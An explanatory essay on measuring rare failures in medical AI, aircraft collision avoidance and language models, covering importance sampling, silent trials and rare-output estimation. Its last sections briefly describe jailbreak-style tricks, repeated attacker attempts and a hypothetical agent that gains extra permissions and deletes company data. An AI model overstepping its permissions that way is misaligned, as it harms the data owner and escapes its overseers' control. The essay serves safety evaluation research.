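If a hospital archive already contains 300 cases of a disease, developers can use those instead of testing 3 million people to find them. They build an enriched test set, in which patients with the disease are much more common than in practice. This is a form of importance sampling, with the archive in place of a simulator that produces extra failures. Liu and Feng say that their "curse of rarity" occurs in medical diagnosis too, but medicine is easier than driving in one respect, because hospitals have been collecting rare cases for decades.

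An enriched test set might contain 500 patients with the disease and 500 without. If the program flags 490 of the first group and 15 of the second, 97 per cent of the patients it flags have the disease. To estimate this percentage in practice, the developer weights the patients as in importance sampling. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, the weights are 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, for patients with the disease and about 2 for the others. The weighted totals of flagged patients are then 0.098 with the disease and 30 without, so only about 1 in 300 of the people flagged in practice would have the disease.

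Each healthy patient therefore counts 10,000 times as much as each ill one, and a set designed to measure misses can give a poor estimate of false alarms. Even if the program had cleared all 500 healthy patients, the developer could rule out only false-alarm rates above 0.6 per cent. There could still be up to 6,000 false alarms per million people, compared with 100 real cases.

Weighting by prevalence corrects the proportions of ill and healthy patients, but not the mix of cases within each group. Suppose a program misses 1 per cent of obvious tumours and 20 per cent of subtle ones. If 90 per cent of the tumours in the test set are obvious, the measured miss rate is 2.9 per cent. If only 60 per cent are obvious in practice, the true miss rate is 8.6 per cent, and adjusting for how common the disease is won't correct the estimate. The developer could also reweight by subtlety, but would need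 to know what share of tumours are subtle in practice. Tumours that no doctor ever found can't be in the archive, so they can't be given any weight.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. Someone who tested the update only on cancers found at screening would have seen the share without a top score fall by half, and would not have known that the program scored interval cancers no better than before.

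Counting every high score as a detection can overstate how many cancers a program finds. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed earlier scans from 46 women with interval cancers. The program marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in another 11. Ignoring location would raise its apparent detection rate from 35 to 59 per cent.

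### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A developer can weight subtle tumours correctly only if somebody has labelled them as subtle. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when such labels are missing. Hidden stratification means that a single label, such as "lung cancer", covers several kinds of case that a program may handle very differently.

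A program found 98.1 per cent of hip fractures in X-rays from an Australian hospital. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The program's sensitivity was only 90 per cent for the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6 per cent of the total but about a third of the misses. That estimate is based on about four misses, so the miss rate for subtle fractures could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 per cent.

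Their second, more worrying example concerned pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The program was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through its errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers measured performance with and without drains using the AUC, which is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

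The program is most needed for patients who have not yet been treated, but 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The overall figure therefore mainly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also look for patterns in the program's errors, which is how the drain subgroup was found, but a very rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form a pattern. Finally, a computer can group images that the program processes similarly and compare the groups' error rates. This worked for drains, which appeared in 17 per cent of the images in one high-error group and 84 per cent of those in a low-error group. It worked much worse on X-rays of limbs and joints, where the two groups contained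 similar shares of the known subtypes.

The original labels for the limb and joint X-rays marked only 60 per cent of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, so some of the program's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. In medicine, the record of what was wrong with the patient is often itself a judgement, unlike the record of whether a driverless car hit something.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for improving a program's performance in the patient group where it does worst usually assume that developers know the groups. It proposes a way to find the groups when hospital records are incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that sorting patients by recorded details can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Grouping images by the features a network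 has learned may not reveal them either, because training tends to make the network ignore differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as how a scanner processed the image.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can differ as much as groups of patients do. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, released a program that used those records to predict sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan then checked the program on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021.

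*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports an AUC of 0.63 for a sepsis prediction program in one external test. The program caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so each correct warning came with about seven false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in other external tests.

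One possible reason is that the program used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the program may have learned partly from their suspicions. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and let each hospital adjust the program to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version everywhere, but its performance still varied:

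| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

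The Oregon hospital had the second-lowest AUC but the most reliable warnings, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth. The best alert threshold also differed so much between hospitals that one couldn't safely copy another's.

The last column includes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had the blood count that the program needs. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing the program's predictions, but the program can't help them. At Michigan, the program caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases.

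Wong and colleagues also checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But some groups were so small that a serious weakness could easily go unnoticed. Michigan had 32 Asian patients with sepsis, and if the program caught 19 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity would run from about 40 to 76 per cent.

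By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

### What the MASAI trial can say

Wong and colleagues measured how well a program predicted sepsis, but not whether using it helped patients. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden came closer to testing whether patients benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

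Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers for up to two years, because a cancer that appears soon after a clear result may be one the screening missed.

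| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Specificity | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The estimated change was a fall of 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The trial therefore met its goal, but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. An 18 per cent rise would mean about 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women.

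Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that the program and radiologists together work well for Swedish women on average. It doesn't show how the program would perform alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

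The trial provides much less evidence about rare cancers, even with more than 100,000 women. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If 6 of the 82 were of one rare type, compared with 2 of the 93, the program might be bad at finding that type, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Researchers would need a trial of about 1.25 million women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling, from 2 such cancers per 53,000 women to 4.

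Larger subgroups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Dense breast tissue makes tumours harder to see, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 280 cancers in each group, but the whole AI group had only about 420, and most women don't have extremely dense breasts. The trial also found no improvement in sensitivity for cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began.

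### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

A company usually knows within seconds that its car has crashed, but the MASAI trial, which enrolled its first women in 2021, did not publish its interval cancer results until 2026. The researchers had earlier compared detection rates in the first 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the result as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. But a detection rate can't show how many cancers a program missed, and by the time researchers know that, the developer may have replaced the program. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, which seems to be the older of the two versions compared above.

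Many misses are never discovered, because doctors typically order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious. If 100 patients have a disease and a program flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80 per cent. But if only 5 of the other 20 are diagnosed while the hospital is still following them, the records will show 80 detections and 5 misses, a sensitivity of 94 per cent. The patients most likely to drop out of the records, such as those who move away or can't afford to return, may also be the ones for whom the program works worst.

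A company can have people review a random sample of uneventful drives to check them, but a second look at a scan doesn't always show whether the patient has cancer. In the study of 46 interval cancers, radiologists found no sign of cancer in 19 of the earlier scans, even though they knew the women had later developed it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found no such signs in 82 of 119 cases in Switzerland. Giving a random sample of cleared patients a more accurate test would reveal more misses, but it costs money and may expose healthy people to radiation or surgery.

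Doctors also change the outcomes a program predicts when they act on its warnings. Suppose 100 patients are about to deteriorate, the program flags 60 of them, and prompt treatment stops 30 of those 60 from deteriorating. The hospital will record 70 deteriorations, 30 of which the program flagged. The program's sensitivity will appear to be 43 per cent instead of 60, and the 30 patients treated successfully will count as false alarms.

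With sepsis, the error can go the other way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the prediction appear correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a case. Wong and colleagues note that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the second version came into use, which makes a large effect less likely. But the rate could also have stayed the same if alerts caused some patients to be counted and a similar number to be overlooked.

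Simulation helps less in medicine than it does with cars. Engineers can check a driving simulator against a test track, but researchers can't give volunteers tumours to check whether simulated ones are realistic. Developers can add artificial tumours to real scans, but they have to base them on tumours that doctors have already found, so the earliest or most unusual ones may be missing. Simulating how a disease progresses under treatment is harder, because the model has to include what the doctors will do. Simulating how people will react to a driverless car is similarly difficult, but engineers can observe those reactions on the road within seconds.

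### Silent trials and monitoring

Hospitals can avoid some of these problems with a silent trial, in which the program analyses data from real patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the results. The trial tests the program on the hospital's own equipment, records and mix of patients without affecting anyone's treatment. It is the closest medical equivalent to running new driving software in the background while a person drives the car.

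A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the warnings, and it doesn't reveal diseases that doctors never diagnose. It can also be hard to arrange once a hospital depends on an earlier program. In the sepsis study, the first version ran silently after the second had taken over the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care. If the second version's alerts changed what doctors ordered, the comparison may have slightly favoured that version.

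A silent trial does not solve the sample-size problem either. Michigan's part of the study covered 32,642 visits over four months and included 1,345 cases of sepsis, but a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would have produced about three cases. Detecting all three would rule out only miss rates above 63 per cent. A hundred hospitals of the same size could together collect about 330 cases in four months, enough for the 1 per cent bound if the program missed none. But the bound would apply to the average across hospitals, and the sepsis results show how misleading such an average can be.

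Once a program is in use, hospitals can monitor it for sudden changes. Simple counts are often the most useful, provided that someone keeps them separately for each stratum. For example, a program might normally flag 100 of a hospital's 2,000 scans a month. If a new scanner takes a tenth of the images and the program flags none of them, the expected total falls to 90, which is well within the usual variation. But the new scanner's own count is zero instead of the expected 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 months.

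This kind of monitoring finds faults that change how often the program raises an alarm, but it won't reveal that the program has always missed a rare type of tumour. To discover that, a hospital has to link later diagnoses to the program's original results, as MASAI did, and keep doing so for years.

### The FDA's rules for updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these programs as medical devices. By 2025 it had authorised about 1,250 devices that use AI (Medical Device Network, 2025). Developers often want to retrain a program after release, but some of the earlier evidence may then no longer apply.

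The FDA lets a manufacturer address part of this in advance with a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance is not binding, and changes outside the plan may need a separate review.

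A predetermined change control plan generally can't change a program's intended use. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* says that international guidance for medical software, published in 2026, also assumes that the intended use stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't use a plan for retraining an adult chest X-ray program to extend it to children, just as a robotaxi company can't rely on its record in city streets when it moves onto freeways.

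Agreeing on the tests beforehand makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose whichever result looks best, but how well this works depends on what the tests cover. An update like the one in the mammogram comparison would pass easily if the plan measured only cancers found at screening. A better plan would specify the subgroups in which the program must not get worse and the number of cases needed from each, and would require fresh cases from time to time. If a manufacturer tries ten unacceptable updates, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40 per cent.

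Generative AI makes planning harder because a program that answers questions in ordinary language can receive almost any input. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from clinical conditions. That evidence could come from past patients, a silent trial or, where the risk justifies it, a prospective study. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses.

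The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This makes sense for failures that are common and quickly noticed, such as a program recommending an obviously wrong dose to doctors. It makes much less sense for missed cases of a rare cancer, because hundreds of hospitals could use the program for years before anyone had enough confirmed cases to see the pattern.

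## Aircraft collision avoidance and language models

A collision between two airliners is known about immediately, whereas a hospital may not learn for years that a program missed a tumour. The difficulty for engineers is that such collisions are extremely rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the current rate for jet transport at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Jets fly about 75 million hours a year worldwide, so this rate implies about one collision every nine years. By comparison, a language model that writes a billion responses a day produces 650 million in about 16 hours.

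Airspace design and air traffic controllers keep most aircraft well apart. If both fail, an onboard system detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. TCAS, the system airliners have widely used since the 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its replacement, ACAS X, looks up the situation in a table of numbers and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. A computer calculated the table by working backwards from possible collisions, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an instruction.

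The table in ACAS X comes from a mathematical model of how aircraft and pilots behave, not directly from recorded examples, so ACAS X isn't strictly a learned system. But its developers still had to rely heavily on simulation, because it has no hand-written rules that a reviewer could check one by one.

### Millions of simulated encounters

The developers first needed to know how aircraft behave near each other. They used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States to build encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths. One part of each model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another draws how they change from moment to moment. The models preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. If a controller is in contact with the aircraft, the model draws both paths together, because the controller's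 instructions affect both.

The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than 1 in 10 of these would be actual collisions. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate much less to estimate collisions from these events than to estimate fatal car crashes from hard braking.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report how a development version of ACAS X compared with TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters:

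| Encounters simulated | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17 per cent |
| 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20 per cent |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54 per cent |

If every encounter in the largest set counts equally, these rates imply about 33,000 near collisions with TCAS and 27,000 with ACAS X. Chance could then change the 17 per cent reduction by only about one percentage point. But the reduction in the smallest set is three times as large, so the choice of encounters affects the result here far more than the number of encounters does.

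The rates are also per encounter. To get rates per flight hour, engineers have to multiply them by how often such encounters happen, as with driving scenarios.

A system could prevent more collisions by alerting pilots constantly, but they would soon stop trusting it. In another set of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X issued 121,267 alerts and TCAS issued 252,656. The developers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X and rerunning the simulations to get an acceptable balance between preventing collisions and avoiding needless alerts.

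### Searching for the remaining near collisions

Lee and colleagues also used adaptive stress testing to find likely ways that prototypes of ACAS X could fail. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. As with the truck tests, these percentages don't measure the risk in use, and the researchers had also chosen difficult starting positions.

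In some of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulator allowed for a pilot to react. An instruction to climb could then send the aircraft now below towards the one above. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and ended up following the same instruction, so they got closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The search found the problem independently, which is good evidence that it can find real faults.

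Another version of the search looked for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. From 2,700 starting situations, it produced 27,000 flight paths, of which 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When the researchers swapped the two systems, they found 39 that ended in a near collision only under TCAS. These counts are weak evidence of which system is safer, and the large simulations are much better evidence. But the individual cases show the drawback of ACAS X's tendency to alert later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A car company could use the same method to compare each software release with the previous one.

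The simulator also limited what the search could find, because Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always follow the system's instructions after a short delay. It could not reproduce the sequence that led to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. Even if ACAS X had handled all of them perfectly, this would rule out only failure rates above about 1.1 per cent, by the rule of three. Katz and colleagues explain that these flights helped the team to correct the simulator, hear from pilots and find faults, and weren't meant to prove the system safe. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS X for nine months in ordinary service, which led to changes in how it tracked other aircraft and warned of them.

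Researchers can keep checking TCAS and ACAS X after release because both systems automatically broadcast every instruction they give. They can combine these broadcasts with records of nearby traffic to see what each system was responding to. The broadcasts don't include encounters in which a system should have given an instruction but didn't, so researchers would have to find those in the traffic records.

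### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies separately to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to accidents of all kinds. The European certification guidance AMC 25.1309 explains how the limit was derived. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

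Engineers calculate failure rates as low as one in a billion flight hours from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Nobody expected manufacturers to demonstrate such a rate by flying, which by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 40 years of flying by all the world's jets. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The calculation assumes the failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for single events, such as an engine bursting, that could disable both systems.

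Software doesn't wear out the way a pump does, so the guidance doesn't assign it a failure rate in this way. Instead, it requires developers to follow stricter procedures when an error could have worse consequences. They trace the code to written requirements and check that tests have exercised it. This is hard with a neural network, because the value of a particular weight can't be traced to any requirement.

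ACAS X is the last of several protections, so it doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion encounters. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. A system that fails in 1 of every 62 dangerous encounters is very useful after controllers have prevented nearly all such encounters, though it would be far too unreliable to separate aircraft by itself. It is also far easier to test than a system that can fail only once in a billion encounters. A driverless car usually has no equivalent of the controller, so its own software has to prevent most of the danger.

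### European guidance on learned components

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people and AI that acts under human oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they include supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general requirements to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

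In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third version of its technical guidance. EASA says this version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to more advanced automation, in which people may have little or no opportunity to intervene.

EASA's (2026) summary for a conference of aviation authorities lists what the authorities might ask of a developer. The developer should state what the component does and the conditions in which it will operate, much like an ODD. It should show that the data represent those conditions, that the component works on data it hasn't seen, and that small changes in its inputs don't disrupt its performance. Testing should include abnormal conditions and edge cases, and somebody should monitor the component for changes in its data or performance. EASA also warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough.

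The summary does not specify a failure rate or number of test cases. For a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, even 300,000 independent, representative landings without an error would rule out only error rates above 1 in 100,000. These tests could not show that the network met the one-in-a-billion limit, so the manufacturer would need other protections that still work when the network is wrong.

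For a small network, mathematical proof can sometimes provide stronger evidence than testing. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS X tables in less memory, then used formal methods to check their behaviour. For example, they can check that a network always advises climbing when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below. Such a proof covers every case that meets its conditions, however rare. This is practical partly because the table for vertical instructions uses only five variables, including the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, whereas a camera image contains far more.

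### When a one-in-a-billion output happens daily

If each of a billion responses a day has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a particular harmful output, that output will appear once a day on average. It will appear at least once on about 63 per cent of days.

In three days of use, a developer could collect the 3 billion responses needed to rule out this rate, but would still have to check them. A program that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe responses would raise 100,000 false alarms a day and find, on average, one real case. The developer would also prefer to know the risk before release.

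Language models have an advantage over cars and aircraft because researchers can calculate the exact probability of a given response, which they cannot do for an event such as a driver braking late. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the exact probability of the whole response to that request.

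### Rare requests and rare responses

A rare output can come from an unusual request or from an unlucky choice of tokens in response to an ordinary one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first kind. They generated random inputs for three very small models and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, but each estimation method could run a model only about 65,000 times.

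One approach, importance sampling, used inputs that made the chosen token more likely. The other extrapolated from ordinary runs. Its main version split the numbers inside the model from each run into two parts, then combined each first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 runs into about 4 billion artificial cases. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling usually did best.

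Each approach has a weakness that also appears in car testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

Wu and Hilton checked their results against about 4.3 billion ordinary runs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times on average in that many runs, so the reference figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

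*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind of rare output. It kept the request fixed and estimated how often the model's random choices lead to an unwanted response. It tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion.

Their method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, samples responses from the altered model, and corrects for the change. Both models give the exact probability of each response, so the researchers can calculate the importance weights for this correction exactly. They train the altered model using a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, so they don't need to have seen an example of the event. They also penalise the altered model for departing too far from the original, which helps prevent a few responses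 from dominating the estimate.

In the tests that were easiest to verify, the event was that a chosen token appeared in the response. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including the computing needed to alter the model. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method improved efficiency by 10 to 20 times for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

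These estimates can still be rough. With 128 responses per estimate from the smaller model, the typical 95th-percentile error for events this rare was a factor of about 16. A harmful output that happened once a day might therefore appear to happen once every 16 days, or 16 times a day. That may be accurate enough to decide which problem to fix first, but not to show that a model narrowly meets a safety limit.

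The researchers chose simple events because they could check the answers precisely. If a model gives a token a probability of 2 × 10^(−11) at each of 50 steps, the chance that the token appears is about 1 in a billion. The researchers can calculate this from responses that never contain the token. For the rarest events tested, such calculations gave reference figures with a standard error of about 1 per cent.

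There is no such shortcut for most harmful actions. An AI agent might destroy a company's data by obtaining extra permissions and issuing a delete command. Yang and colleagues suggest training the altered model to issue that command more often and counting only the cases in which it deletes the data. But the original model might also destroy data by overwriting files, and the estimate would probably be too low if the altered model rarely did this.

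Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to misbehave on each request in a sample, then used extreme value theory to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of requests. For example, suppose 1 in 100 requests has at least a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful response, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the same pattern continued, 1 in a million requests would have at least a 1 per cent chance. This method can predict risks that the original sample was too small to reveal, whereas Yang and colleagues' method gives a more direct estimate for one request. But the prediction can fail if a new kind of request doesn't follow the pattern.

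### Which driving methods carry over

Aviation has well-measured traffic, and language models have outputs whose probabilities developers can calculate. These advantages make different methods useful:

| Method | Aircraft collision avoidance | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failure-free use | Far too slow for collisions | Fast, but quickly out of date if requests change |
| Near misses | Useful, with a fixed definition and radar records | Token probabilities can reveal some dangers before they occur |
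| Importance sampling | Works if the encounter model is accurate | Works best for responses to a given request |
| Searching for failures | Finds faults within the simulator's limits | Finds faults, but users search for them too |
| Estimating unseen situations | Reasonable while traffic changes slowly | Unreliable when people look for new ways to cause failures |

As air traffic grew over the decades, TCAS began to give too many needless alerts. For new kinds of aircraft, engineers sometimes have too little data and must rely on expert judgement. In January 2025, an airliner collided with an Army helicopter over Washington. TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, so better testing of whether it met its design would not have prevented the accident. A version of ACAS X for helicopters may help cover such cases.

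A language model can start producing many more harmful responses overnight without changing at all, because the requests it receives can change. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day, and ordinary requests produce one harmful response a day. If 1 in 100,000 requests uses a trick that elicits a harmful response 1 per cent of the time, those requests will produce another 100 a day. If somebody publishes a version of the trick that works half the time, and it replaces the old one, those requests will produce 5,000.

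Developers can still weight the results for each kind of request by how common it is, as engineers do with driving scenarios, and update the weights when ordinary use changes. This doesn't work for a trick that nobody has discovered. Good–Turing estimation doesn't work either, because attackers look for requests unlike past ones.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful response, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate across all users is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Developers need to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, and whether they could detect and stop the attacker before then.

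Developers don't need a simulator to test a model that only writes text, because they can run the same model that the public will use. If an agent can change files or make purchases, developers can't safely let it make thousands of mistakes on real systems. They have to build copies of those systems, so simulator fidelity matters again.
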